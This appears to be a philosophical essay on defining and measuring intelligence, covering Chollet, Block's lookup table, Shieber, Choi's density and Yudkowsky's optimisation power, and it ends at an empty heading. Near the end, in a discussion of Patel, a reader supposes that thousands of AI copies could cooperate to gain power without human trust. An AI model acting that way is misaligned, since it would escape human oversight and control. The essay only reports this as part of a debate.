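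Bertrand and colleagues also showed that Elo can put players in the wrong order even when there are no cycles. Suppose Ann scores 0.55 against both Bob and Cat, and Bob scores 0.95 against Cat. Ann is favored against both, but if they all play equally often, Bob averages 0.70 per game and Ann only 0.55, so Elo rates Bob higher. Bertrand and colleagues handle such cases by giving each player a second number, which measures how reliably they beat weaker players and lose to stronger ones. Whether Elo's order is a mistake depends on the question, since Ann is the better choice for a match against Bob but Bob would do better in a tournament with many players like Cat.

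### Intelligent at chess

The case for calling a chess engine intelligent is that, given the same position and the same goal, it chooses better moves than any person. Anyone who badly needed to find the best move would ask the engine, and would be foolish to ignore its answer just because it can't do unrelated tasks. On the utility view, this makes the engine intelligent at chess but leaves open how well it would decide about anything else.

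A sceptic can reply that "intelligent at chess" just means "good at chess". A defender of the utility view has to accept this, because on that view intelligence is nothing more than deciding well in a context. Many people think intelligence should explain *why* someone is good at chess, and for them this is a real weakness of the view.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, makes the best-known case against measuring intelligence this way. He argues that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like, either by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's designers did, or by supplying more training data. If an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution as a program, Chollet thinks the program is "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" used to write down a proof. The intelligence was the engineer's, because the engineer could have solved many other puzzles.

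Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, counts another kind of human help, the settings that engineers must choose when building a system. He classes chess engines as narrow systems, and ranks systems between narrow and general intelligence by how few of these settings they need to perform competitively across varied tasks.

Chollet cites OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, as an example of skill produced by large amounts of training. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players at a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

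This is good evidence that the system was brittle, but it also fits the utility view. OpenAI Five decided extremely well against opponents who were new to it but badly against those who had a few days to study its habits, so it would have scored lower on a test that included the second group.

### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across some range of tasks. He turns this into a formula. Leaving out some averaging over the different ways that training could go, each task contributes:

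value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The value is how much we care about the task, and the skill is how well the system ends up doing it. The other terms are based on Kolmogorov complexity, or the lengths of shortest programs:

- *Generalisation difficulty* is the fraction of the shortest good solution that would still be missing if one had the simplest program that did best in training, plus the system as it was at the start.
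- *Priors* are the fraction of that solution already present in the system at the start.
- *Experience* is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, measured against the length of the solution. If a slow learner fails to absorb something, it counts again the next time, so this number can be greater than 1.

With invented numbers, and with value and skill both set at 1, three equally good chess players would come out like this:

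| How the player was made | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers wrote in the whole solution | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A slow learner practised a great deal | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| A fast learner practised less | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Under the utility view, these players would score equally at chess because they play equally well. Under Chollet's formula, the fast learner scores five times as high as the slow one, and the hand-built player scores zero. Like universal intelligence, the formula depends on shortest programs, which nobody can find in general, so it is more useful as a guide for designing tests than as something to calculate.

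Chollet still agrees with parts of the utility view. He writes that general intelligence is "not a binary property" and ties it to a range of tasks whose value is subjective. He also accepts that performance is the right measure when people only want a system to perform a particular task. He offers his definition as a useful one for people trying to build flexible AI, not as the only correct one.

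### The engine that taught itself

Chollet's argument is easy to apply to Deep Blue because people wrote its knowledge in. It is harder to apply to DeepMind's AlphaZero, whose designers gave it the rules of chess and a general search method but no human games to copy. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and the same approach also worked for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

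By Chollet's standard, AlphaZero had fewer chess priors than Deep Blue and needed vastly more experience. It played millions of games, while a person who played ten a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. If we look only at practice, a human grandmaster is a far more efficient learner. But people bring other knowledge to their first game, such as a sense of space and of what an opponent with a goal might do. Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, so comparing AlphaZero with a grandmaster isn't quite fair.

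Chollet's definition also treats the training algorithm as the "intelligent system". The finished player is a "skill program", which is the output of intelligence and has none of its own. Under this definition, the chess engine on a person's laptop is not intelligent, however it learned to play, unless it is still learning.

*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) avoids this result by separating how efficiently a system is learning from how much useful structure it has already acquired. A system that has stopped learning has an efficiency of zero, "not zero intelligence". This seems right, because a grandmaster who learned nothing after the age of forty would still be worth consulting about a chess position, and most people would call her intelligent.

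An even stranger case is a being born knowing how to handle every situation it would ever face. It would have nothing to learn, so its generalisation difficulty would be zero, and so would its intelligence by Chollet's formula. On the utility view, it would get the highest possible score. Although some people would say the being didn't need intelligence, few would say it had none.

Responses to Chollet are mixed. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) adopts his definition, partly because it avoids giving animals credit for complex skills that natural selection built in. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning is all we ordinarily mean by intelligence, but accepts it as one sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the practical concern that ARC, the set of grid puzzles Chollet designed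 to test his idea, might measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

We can fit much of what Chollet wants into the utility view by changing the test. We could give several systems an unfamiliar game and a hundred practice rounds, then score their decisions. Efficient learners will do better, and if the game is really new, nobody can train a system on it in advance. But the utility view is incompatible with the idea that skill stops counting once we learn that it took a lot of training. The amount of training doesn't make the chess moves any worse, though it matters to whoever pays for it and helps us predict how the system will do on the next task.

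### The standard that moves

People have long complained that the standard for intelligence moves whenever a machine meets it. The writer Pamela McCorduck described a "chorus of critics" who answered each success, such as a program that played good checkers, with "that's not thinking". Another writer, Reed, remarked that people would regard him as highly bright if *he* beat the world chess champion. Desmond and Haslam compared intelligence to a rainbow to describe a similar pattern.

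Chollet quotes both McCorduck and Reed and thinks the complaint rests on a confusion. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. A machine can become good at chess in other ways, so its skill may not be evidence of that ability. In the 1970s, many researchers thought that to master chess, a program would need planning, learning and many other abilities that people use. Deep Blue did it mostly with search. On this account, chess had never been the standard for intelligence, and the critics were correcting a mistake about what the game tests.

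That is a good defence of anyone who treated chess as a sign of general intelligence and then found that it was a poor one, but not of people who keep finding new reasons to deny that machines are intelligent without saying what would change their minds. Chollet does commit to a standard, which is that skill at a task shows intelligence only if the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range. On the utility view, the standard doesn't need to change, because Deep Blue's moves were just as good after people understood how it found them.

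In an exchange on an online forum, one user said that chess programs look intelligent but aren't. This user described intelligence as a threshold that people generally pass and the things around them don't, and considered the ability to deal with new information and environments very important. The other user saw no use in distinguishing true from apparent intelligence. If we already know that an object is blue, egg-shaped and contains palladium, this user argued, we learn nothing more by asking whether it "really" belongs to a category we made up for such objects.

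The first user replied that whether a definition is correct depends on its purpose. Deciding whether to let an AI loose to explore a planet requires a different definition of "intelligent" than deciding whether to trust it with a laser cutter. The second user then suggested that a system is less intelligent the more often it produces bad results by accident. The first user answered that a calculator hardly ever does this, yet nobody thinks it is intelligent.

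The calculator example is a fair objection to the utility view, which has to score a calculator highly at arithmetic if calculators decide anything at all. But the first user's remark about purposes fits the utility view better than it fits a threshold. Someone about to give a system control of a laser cutter needs to know how well it makes decisions with one, and someone sending it to another planet needs to know how well it copes with surprises. Neither could learn this from a single line between intelligent and unintelligent systems.

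## A lookup table that answers like a person

A calculator works out a product, while a printed multiplication table already lists it. People use both methods. In an example from *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021), a girl who knows the single-digit products by heart looks them up in memory. If she had also memorised all the two- and three-digit products, she would never need to calculate those either. On the utility view, she scores the same either way, because her answers are equally good. That seems harmless for arithmetic, but a large enough table could also supply the replies in a conversation.

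A machine passes Alan Turing's test if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it can't tell it from a person. In 1956, McCarthy, who later ascribed beliefs to thermostats, and the mathematician Claude Shannon objected that a machine with a stored response to every possible input would pass, but wouldn't fit our usual idea of thinking. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) quotes their objection.

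### Aunt Bertha on tape

The philosopher Ned Block turned this into a full argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). His target was the idea that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The argument goes like this:

1. In an hour, a person can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences.
2. Some of these strings read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. A large and clever team could in principle list them all, perhaps by writing down what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
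3. A very simple machine can converse by using the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the strings that begin with those three sentences, and so on.
4. The machine can therefore reply sensibly to anything a judge says within the hour, so by the definition it is intelligent.
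5. But it plainly isn't. Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
6. The definition is therefore wrong, and intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

The same method would work for a robot. If its cameras sent pictures made of black and white dots, it could receive only a finite number of picture sequences in an hour, and programmers could list a response to each.

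Suppose Aunt Bertha's replies get a normalised score of 0.9, with random typing as the baseline. A lookup table of her replies also gets 0.9, so on the utility view, the table and the aunt are equally intelligent at an hour's conversation.

Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason, not in the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Few people would accept in either sense that a recording is as intelligent as the woman whose replies it contains, so it isn't enough for a defender of the utility view to answer that Block is talking about something else.

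### More histories than atoms

*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) uses Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character, so each additional character doubles the number of plausible conversations. An exchange of 5,000 characters, which takes about five minutes to speak, allows 2^5000 conversations, or about 10^1505. An exchange of 266 characters allows about 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

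Block reached a similar figure for an hour's test by a rougher method. He assumed that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that the test uses about a hundred of them, which gives 10^1500 strings. He also described a smaller machine that stores a tree with one reply to each remark, so only the judge's remarks multiply the branches. If the judge types half of the 5,000 characters, the tree still needs about 4 × 10^752 branches.

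None of this troubled Block, because his argument needs the machine to be possible only in logic. If intelligence *is* the capacity to reply sensibly, then anything with that capacity must be intelligent, even in a universe with different physics. The utility view must meet the same standard if it is meant as an account of what intelligence is. Someone who offers it only as a useful way of scoring real systems can worry much less about a machine that nobody could build.

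*The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) points out that people can't be using a lookup table to hold conversations, because the table wouldn't fit in the universe.

### Accepting the table

One can agree that the table is intelligent. Shieber explains the appeal of this view with two comparisons. A boy can fake a cold, because a cold is a germ as well as a set of symptoms. But someone who speaks perfect Italian for an hour can't be faking fluency, because fluency is speaking like that. If intelligence is like fluency in this respect, the table is intelligent.

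This reply leaves the utility view intact. The table would have done just as well if the judge had asked something else, so its success is not luck. A defender of the view can add that the score applies only to conversations of up to an hour, after which the table has no replies. Block answers that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years.

The reply is consistent, but Aunt Bertha had to think of her answers and the table doesn't. A defender who accepts the table as intelligent has to describe that difference without mentioning intelligence.

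### Whose puns are they?

Another reply, which Block himself makes, is that the intelligence in the conversation belongs to the people who filled the table. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it as an answer to that remark. Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because a sensible person is at the other end. Unlike the person on the radio, the programmers never hear the questions.

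This reasoning doesn't apply to every machine that people build. Block allows that engineers could give a machine general principles for learning and solving problems. The machine's intelligence would then be its own, just as a child's is, however much the parents contributed.

His other example is Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones always scores exactly one point from the two games. That is a respectable result against such opponents, and Jones seems brilliant until somebody finds out how he does it. On the utility view, we can expose Jones by widening the context, because he would do badly against a single opponent. This doesn't work for the table, because it has a good reply to everything that could come up in the hour.

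For the utility view, the reply separates how good a decision is from who deserves credit for it, much as the thermostat's engineers may deserve credit for the warm room. The table still scores 0.9, but its programmers get the credit. This stops working if the table came about by cosmic accident, with every sensible string falling into place by chance, because then there is nobody else who could have the intelligence. Block thinks this machine would be as unintelligent as the original, because its processing would be just as elementary. His objection is to the process, and the programmers only help explain how such a simple process could look so clever.

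### What the process has to be like

Block's version of the process view doesn't require intelligent beings to think as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychology works on quite different principles from ours. Calling them unintelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". On his view, there may be many ways to be intelligent, and his argument needs only one way of producing good behaviour that doesn't count as intelligent.

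Earlier, a defender of the utility view could say that any difference in process would show up as a difference in utility over more contexts. Block rules out this answer by imagining that the programmers go on extending the strings forever, still without hearing the questions, so the machine never runs out of replies. If it answers as Aunt Bertha would in every conversation, however long, there is no difference in utility between them, even though she is thinking and the machine is searching a list.

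Block is much less clear about what the table lacks. He calls it "richness" of information processing, suggests that it has something to do with applying abstract principles, and admits that he wishes he could say more. He compares himself to someone who rejects a definition of life because it makes paper clips alive, which one can do without having a better definition. This kind of argument is enough to refute a definition of intelligence, but it doesn't provide a way to measure intelligence. Two people who agree about the table could still disagree about a slime mould or a chess engine, and they couldn't use "richness" to settle the disagreement.

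Block also had trouble deciding which other processes to exclude. At the end of the paper, he doubts that a robot would be thinking if it worked out what you would say from a complete description of your psychology. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that this doubt went too far.

### What a minute of conversation can rule out

Shieber accepts that the table is logically possible and that passing Turing's test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He argues that passing the test is still overwhelming evidence that a machine isn't using a table.

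His argument resembles estimating the size of a red area on a board by throwing darts at random. If most darts land in the red area, it is probably large. Similarly, if a machine can reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations of some length, the chance that it succeeds in more than three quarters of k randomly chosen ones is below e^(−k/16). This limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

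A machine that passes must therefore be able to handle at least half of all those conversations, and if it works from memory it has to store them. Shieber estimates that the universe can hold about 10^120 bits, and raises this to 10^200 to be generous. An exchange of about 670 characters, which takes less than a minute to speak, has more possible histories than that. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the possible histories of a five-minute conversation would exceed its capacity. Block had suggested that the table might fit inside a head if matter were infinitely divisible, but Shieber replies that physics limits how much information a region can hold, whatever its matter is made of.

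The weak point of Shieber's argument is the random choice of conversations. Real judges tend to start with the same few questions, so a table of common exchanges could do well against them for a while. Block also mentions a hybrid that combines a small table with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. The argument rules out pure memorising, but Shieber acknowledges that it doesn't show that whatever remains is intelligent.

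*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Scott Aaronson, 2011) gives a reason to expect more than tricks from a small program that can talk about anything. To explain how the program manages with so little storage, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting because it suggests that a compact program could have a mind even if an enormous one with identical replies does not, though he declines to take a position on the matter.

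Aaronson uses the table to make a more modest point. Even if two people exchanged 10^20 bits, a table of all their possible conversations would be finite, so no limit on what computers can compute rules out a program that talks like a person. Anyone who thinks such a program is impossible has to argue that every version would be hopelessly inefficient, and nobody knows how to prove that.

If Shieber is right, the utility view is a good guide to real systems, because a system that decides well across a wide enough range of conversations almost certainly isn't a table. But good decisions are then only evidence of intelligence, not intelligence itself. The philosopher James Moor read Turing's test this way. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* notes that, on his reading, later evidence could overturn the verdict, such as opening the machine and finding a list. Someone who holds the process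 view can accept all of this.

### Banning memorisation

The remaining response is to redefine intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly *without* using resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Dennett put this to Block in 1978. Block answered that the new definition concedes his point, because it places a condition on what happens inside the system.

He also thought the condition was ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion long enough to get through a test, some version of his machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since our own thinking may use methods that would become unmanageable on long enough problems. He complained that the condition was ad hoc, too, but Shieber disagrees, because a ban on exponential storage amounts to a ban on memorising, and memorising is what bothers people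 about the table.

The utility view can account for compactness without examining a system's internal workings. The context already covers the resources allowed, so one can set a storage limit and score only the systems that fit within it. With a limit of 10^80 bits, a table for five minutes of conversation is too large, while Aunt Bertha still scores 0.9. But this makes the table's intelligence depend on the limit. If the limit is high enough for the table to fit, the table is again as intelligent as Aunt Bertha, and Block's objection still applies.

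### Memorising and knowing

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, builds compactness into the measure itself. He defines the "intelligence density" of a system as

density = log₂(number of independent outputs) / description length in bits

Two outputs are independent if neither helps to predict the other. The description includes the program and all stored data, but not scratch paper or other working memory. A rock has a density of zero because it has at most one output.

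Multiplication illustrates the measure. Choi estimates that the method children learn at school, including the single-digit table, takes about 800 bits to write down. The figures below come from applying his formula to that method and to a table of every product, where each product takes as many bits as its digits need.

| Digits in each number | Possible questions | Density of table | Density of school method |
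|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 10^20 | 10^−20 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 10^200 | 10^−200 | 0.83 |

The table gets longer with every new question, so its density falls towards zero. The school method stays at 800 bits and can answer an unlimited number of questions, so its density rises without limit. Choi says that a system like the table memorises its subject, while one like the school method *knows* it. He estimates the density of Block's machine at about 10^−400, assuming conversations of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000.

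Choi's measure does not depend on whether a system's answers are right, so it is not a version of the utility view. A program that multiplied correctly and then added one would have almost the same density as the school method. Choi accepts this, and would call a system that generalises wrongly "poorly calibrated" but not unintelligent. He considers correctness separately, when he asks whether a system's outputs mean anything. The measure also does not depend on how a system acquired its method, which is what Chollet wanted to measure.

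### Does this bring back a threshold?

Choi writes that the difference between memorising and knowing "is not a matter of degree but of asymptotic structure", meaning that it concerns what happens as the questions get longer without end. He says the difference emerges from the measure without an imposed threshold, and he does not choose a density as the cutoff. But in his account a system either knows a subject or doesn't, and he treats this as more important than the density, so his account is a threshold view that also includes a scale.

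The scale and the threshold can also give conflicting results. Choi gives a single logic gate a density of 0.25 but says it knows nothing, because it will only ever have two outputs. A human brain has around 10^14 bits in its connections. If it could produce any of 10^400 hundred-word replies, its density would be about 10^−11. Choi reasonably explains that brains give up density for breadth and speed, but this means the graded part of his definition can't rank a brain above a gate.

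The threshold is harder to apply to real systems, which are all finite. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers fails Choi's test, because adding longer numbers would take a bigger circuit. A person who can add single digits and carry would pass if given unlimited paper. The circuit would pass too if we gave it a memory and a short program for adding long numbers in pieces. So the result depends on where we draw the system's boundary and what we imagine supplying from outside. Block, who anticipated this, agreed that people might be able to converse forever under some idealisation, but pointed out that describing the idealisation requires a theory of how their minds work.

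Choi says that in practice we can ask a question so long that the system couldn't plausibly have stored the answer. This test is sensible and purely behavioural. But "so long" is a matter of degree that depends on how much a system can store, and for any fixed length, some finite table would pass.

Finite systems differ in how much they generalise. A full multiplication table for two-digit numbers takes about 133,000 bits, so the school method is some 166 times shorter. For single digits, the table takes about 660 bits, which is shorter than the method. This comparison doesn't depend on infinity or a threshold, but it is still about what is inside the system. On the utility view, generalising counts only when questions come up that have no stored answer. In a shop where no customer buys more than nine of anything and no price exceeds nine pounds, an assistant who knows the single-digit table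 by heart decides as well as one who can multiply, and probably serves people faster.

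## Natural selection, wealth and political power

We can credit the lookup table's conversation to the people who wrote its replies, but nobody designed the first eyes and wings. Natural selection produced them over many generations, as animals that saw or flew slightly better left more offspring. Yet hardly anyone calls natural selection intelligent, or thinks a person becomes more intelligent by inheriting a fortune or winning an election. Natural selection, wealth and political power all bring about things that would otherwise be very unlikely, so anyone who measures intelligence by results has to explain why these don't get the highest scores.

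### Counting the better outcomes

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure such results in 2008, in the blog posts *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. He called it optimisation power, and it takes four steps to work out:

1. Rank all the possible outcomes by the system's preferences, or by whatever its behaviour tends to promote.
2. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one it reached, including that one.
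3. Divide by the total number of outcomes. This gives the chance that a random choice would do at least as well.
4. Take the negative base-2 logarithm, which gives an answer in bits.

Suppose a family ranks sixteen possible holidays and gets its second choice. Two of the sixteen are at least that good, so a random choice would do at least as well 1/8 of the time, and the holiday scores 3 bits. The family's first choice would score 4 bits and its last choice 0. An outcome that a random choice would match or beat once in a million tries scores 19.9 bits.

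This is close to Wolpert and Tumer's fraction, the share of alternatives that an action beats. Actions that beat 99.9% and 99.9999% of their alternatives have nearly the same fraction, but they score about 10 and 20 bits respectively.

Like search efficiency, optimisation power adds up across separate tasks, so solving two puzzles worth 3 bits each scores 6 bits. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post found it strange that using a puzzle-solving machine twice should make it more powerful, and suggested averaging over the results the machine would be expected to produce.

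### Eyes and wings

For natural selection, the outcomes are possible arrangements of living matter, ranked by how well they survive and reproduce. Legg and Hutter point out that if we judged the intelligence of organisms themselves by this standard, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth, which is an odd result.

Nobody can count the possible arrangements, and Yudkowsky admits that exact measurement works only in small, formal problems. But the score must be enormous. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a follow-up from the same year, he uses figures of 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments. If each experiment were an independent random try, the best result would score about 146 bits. A protein that worked only if each of its 100 positions held one particular amino acid out of 20 kinds would score 432 bits, far more than 10^44 random tries could be expected to reach,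 though real proteins have looser requirements.

Natural selection keeps the mutations that help and builds on them, so it isn't a series of independent tries. This is Yudkowsky's answer to creationists, who argue from similar odds that living things must have had a designer. With twenty switches that each have one right setting, a random choice gets them all right about once in a million tries. If they all start wrong, each mutation flips one switch at random and only the improvements survive, getting them all right takes about 72 mutations on average. The result scores 20 bits either way, because optimisation power depends on what a system reaches, not on how many tries it took. If nineteen right settings were no better than none, selection would have nothing to build on and would do no better than chance.

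Sometimes there is no consistent ranking. If gene variant A displaces B, B displaces C and C displaces A, a population can keep changing but return to the same variants, like the game-playing programs that beat each other in a circle. Yudkowsky says that such a process isn't optimising. One reader was less sure, and gave the example of a prisoner whose jailer offers a choice of food, water or a good book every few hours. It makes sense for the prisoner to vary the choice, because what a person needs most depends on what they had last. Similarly, the best gene variant may depend on which variants are already common.

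It is debatable whether natural selection decides anything. It has no sensors and no body, and "selection" is a metaphor for some variants leaving more descendants than others. But births and deaths reflect which variants work, and the make-up of the next generation depends on them. Someone who counts a thermostat's switching as a decision will find it hard to exclude natural selection. One of Yudkowsky's readers also pointed out that animals choose their mates, so part of the selecting involves brains.

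If we score natural selection, the result depends heavily on the baseline. It is far better at making animals than assembling atoms at random, but Yudkowsky thinks it is very bad compared with human engineers.

### Dividing by time or energy

Yudkowsky calls evolution "stupid by human standards", although no engineer can yet build a butterfly. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He thinks evolution does work across domains, since like people, and unlike Deep Blue, it can solve many kinds of problem, from flying to digesting grass. But it is extremely inefficient. An engineer can discard a bad wing after a calculation, while natural selection has to grow the animal and let it die. Yudkowsky suggests measuring intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. He expects that engineers who had 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would make far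 better things than biology has.

Nobody can test that prediction, and it leaves out the natural selection that produced the engineers' brains. A full account of what it took to design a bridge might include the same billions of years of evolution. Yudkowsky also mentions a different measure, based on how much earlier optimisation a result required, and human engineers would look less impressive by that measure.

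Dividing by resources can also change which system comes out ahead. Here are invented figures for two programs that plan delivery routes:

| Program | Optimisation power | Time | Energy | Bits per hour | Bits per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow planner | 20 bits | 10 hours | 1 kWh | 2 | 20 |
| Fast planner | 10 bits | 1 hour | 2 kWh | 10 | 5 |

The slow planner finds the better route and also scores higher per unit of energy, but the fast planner scores five times higher per unit of time.

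Dividing bits by the number of tries can also make a longer search look less efficient. The best of a thousand random tries scores about 10 bits, and the best of a million scores about 20. The longer search makes a thousand times as many tries for twice the bits, so its score per try is 500 times lower, even though both searches use the same method.

The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that dividing by resources made little sense. He proposed using a production function, which describes how a system's output on a task depends on each of its inputs. It can show how much the output rises with a little more of one input, such as memory. Yudkowsky objected that this assumes too much, because someone must first put a value on the inputs and outputs. But he conceded that his own division was "handwaving". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion calculations and another gets 80 bits from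 two trillion, their ratios are equal, but he thought the second was probably better designed. He settled for comparing systems that have the same resources, and accepted that this might rank only some pairs of minds.

Legg and Hutter think the definition of intelligence should not include limits on resources, which they describe as "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real system has limited computing power, there is no need to say so. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines using it were intelligent just because they had plenty of power. They also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. Nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. They describe finding the most efficient algorithms as a key goal of AI research, but they treat "efficiency of intelligence"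 as a separate quantity.

The rat example is a good argument against dividing by brain size, but time seems different. Most people would think someone who solves a puzzle in a minute is better at puzzles than someone who needs a week, and many intelligence tests have time limits. Legg and Hutter's own measure rewards agents that learn from less data, which they call being "data efficient".

Other definitions fall between these two positions. Pei Wang makes scarce knowledge and resources a condition of intelligence, but he doesn't divide performance by the resources used. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as making the best use of limited resources, including time. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel defines it as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", which doesn't mention resources, though he later proposed a formal measure that adjusts for the computing power a system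 uses.

The utility view can treat resources as part of the context, so it doesn't need a general rule for trading bits against hours. If the delivery firm needs a route within two hours, the fast planner is the better decision-maker because the slow one won't have produced a route by then. If the firm can leave a program running overnight, the slow planner is better. If electricity is expensive, the firm can subtract its cost from the value of the route.

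This also deals with exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best. One of Yudkowsky's critics complained that his measure gives this "brain-dead" method full marks. Another participant in the discussion replied that it gets full marks only if it has time to finish. A machine that is still searching when somebody smashes it after a year achieves nothing and scores zero. But the score then measures a program together with its hardware and deadline, so a faster computer can raise it without any change to the program.

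### Rare outcomes and good outcomes

Stuart Armstrong, another writer on the risks of AI, made a different objection in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). Bits measure how hard an outcome is to find by chance, but not how good it is. An AI might find a solution that scores ten thousand bits more than the best human one but is only slightly better. Armstrong thought such an AI would be nothing to fear.

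Some readers replied that this happened because the problem left little room for improvement, not because the measure was flawed. Suppose every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

That is true, but it supports Armstrong's point, because someone who sees only the bits can't tell whether the improvement was large or small. Yudkowsky imagines the opposite case, a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Setting it correctly scores one bit, the same as picking the better of two sandwiches. The normalised score doesn't reflect this difference in stakes either, since it gives 1 for the best choice in both cases. It does distinguish a near miss from a disaster when there are more than two options.

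Rarity is also a poor guide to difficulty. A reader called Toby compared two tasks that each involve producing a string of ten million ones and zeros. In the first, all the digits must be the same, so only two strings qualify and success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must be a music file that sounds nice. Many more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but writing a good song is much harder than the first task, which a few lines of code can solve.

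Yudkowsky answered that the first problem looks easy because people immediately see the pattern. It would be the harder of the two for a system that could only try strings at random and learn whether each one passed. He thought impressiveness is more complicated than optimisation power and has to be built out of it. This is a reasonable defence of the measure as a starting point, but it means more bits don't always indicate more intelligence.

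*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviewed alternatives to the measure, including some that use utilities as well as rankings, and found none fully satisfactory. Its sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), listed the properties that such a measure should have and showed that no measure can have them all.

### Money and a bank password

Hanson also asked how Yudkowsky's idea of intelligence differs from wealth and power, which help people achieve unlikely goals too. One reader suggested that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence. Someone who buys a phone benefits from clever engineering without doing any. Yudkowsky replied that he had never equated intelligence with raw optimisation power, and that this was why his definition required efficiency and a range of domains.

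The utility view offers a more direct answer because it compares a person's decisions with others the same person could have made. As an example with invented figures, suppose an heir and a nurse both invest their savings for a year.

| Investor | Starts with | Random choice | Best attainable | Actual result | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heir | £1,000,000 | £1,050,000 | £1,100,000 | £1,040,000 | −0.2 |
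| Nurse | £1,000 | £1,050 | £1,100 | £1,090 | 0.8 |

The heir gains £40,000 and the nurse £90, but the heir would have gained more by choosing investments at random. More money raises the baseline and the best attainable result as well as the actual one, so it doesn't improve the score.

Knowledge is harder to account for. Another of Yudkowsky's readers imagined that somebody tells the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve far more than Einstein, not through strength or status but because he knows of something to do that wouldn't occur to Einstein. Comparing him with a random baseline doesn't help, because someone typing at random would almost never enter the password, so he still looks brilliant. He looks ordinary only if we compare him with other people who have the password, since nearly all of them would also log in and take the money.

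### Are rulers the most intelligent people alive?

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence in a conversation as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted the objection and added that his definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

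Patel doesn't deny that such people are competent and clever. But he thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and that a president has this authority because millions of people consider the government legitimate. Defining intelligence as skill with abstract ideas would avoid the problem, but the people best at that don't run the world either. Patel guesses that extreme power may be less closely related to this kind of intelligence than to height.

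The argument works well against measuring intelligence by how much a person gets done. Rulers achieve goals in many domains largely because other people make the necessary decisions. Stalin didn't know how to build an atomic bomb, but Soviet physicists built one for him. As with the lookup table, much of the intelligence behind the result was someone else's.

This objection is less effective against the utility view, which would compare a ruler with others with the same office and information. If an average politician in that office would have achieved just as much, the ruler's decisions deserve no special credit.

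Patel also argues that intelligence benefits whole societies more than the people who have it. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Whether Trevithick decided well therefore depends on whose utility we count. He did badly if we judge him by his own wealth, but extremely well if we judge him by the progress of engineering.

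Patel's main concern is AI. He thinks people confuse an AI that is superhuman at science with one that seeks power, and that training a model to write code does little to make it powerful. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the normal way, rather than a single AI outthinking everyone. A reader replied that thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI could cooperate without needing anyone's trust, and that one system could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social skill. Neither claim follows from a definition of intelligence. A high score for coding or chess doesn't show how well a system would decide when it needed people's support.

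### Starting from the same position

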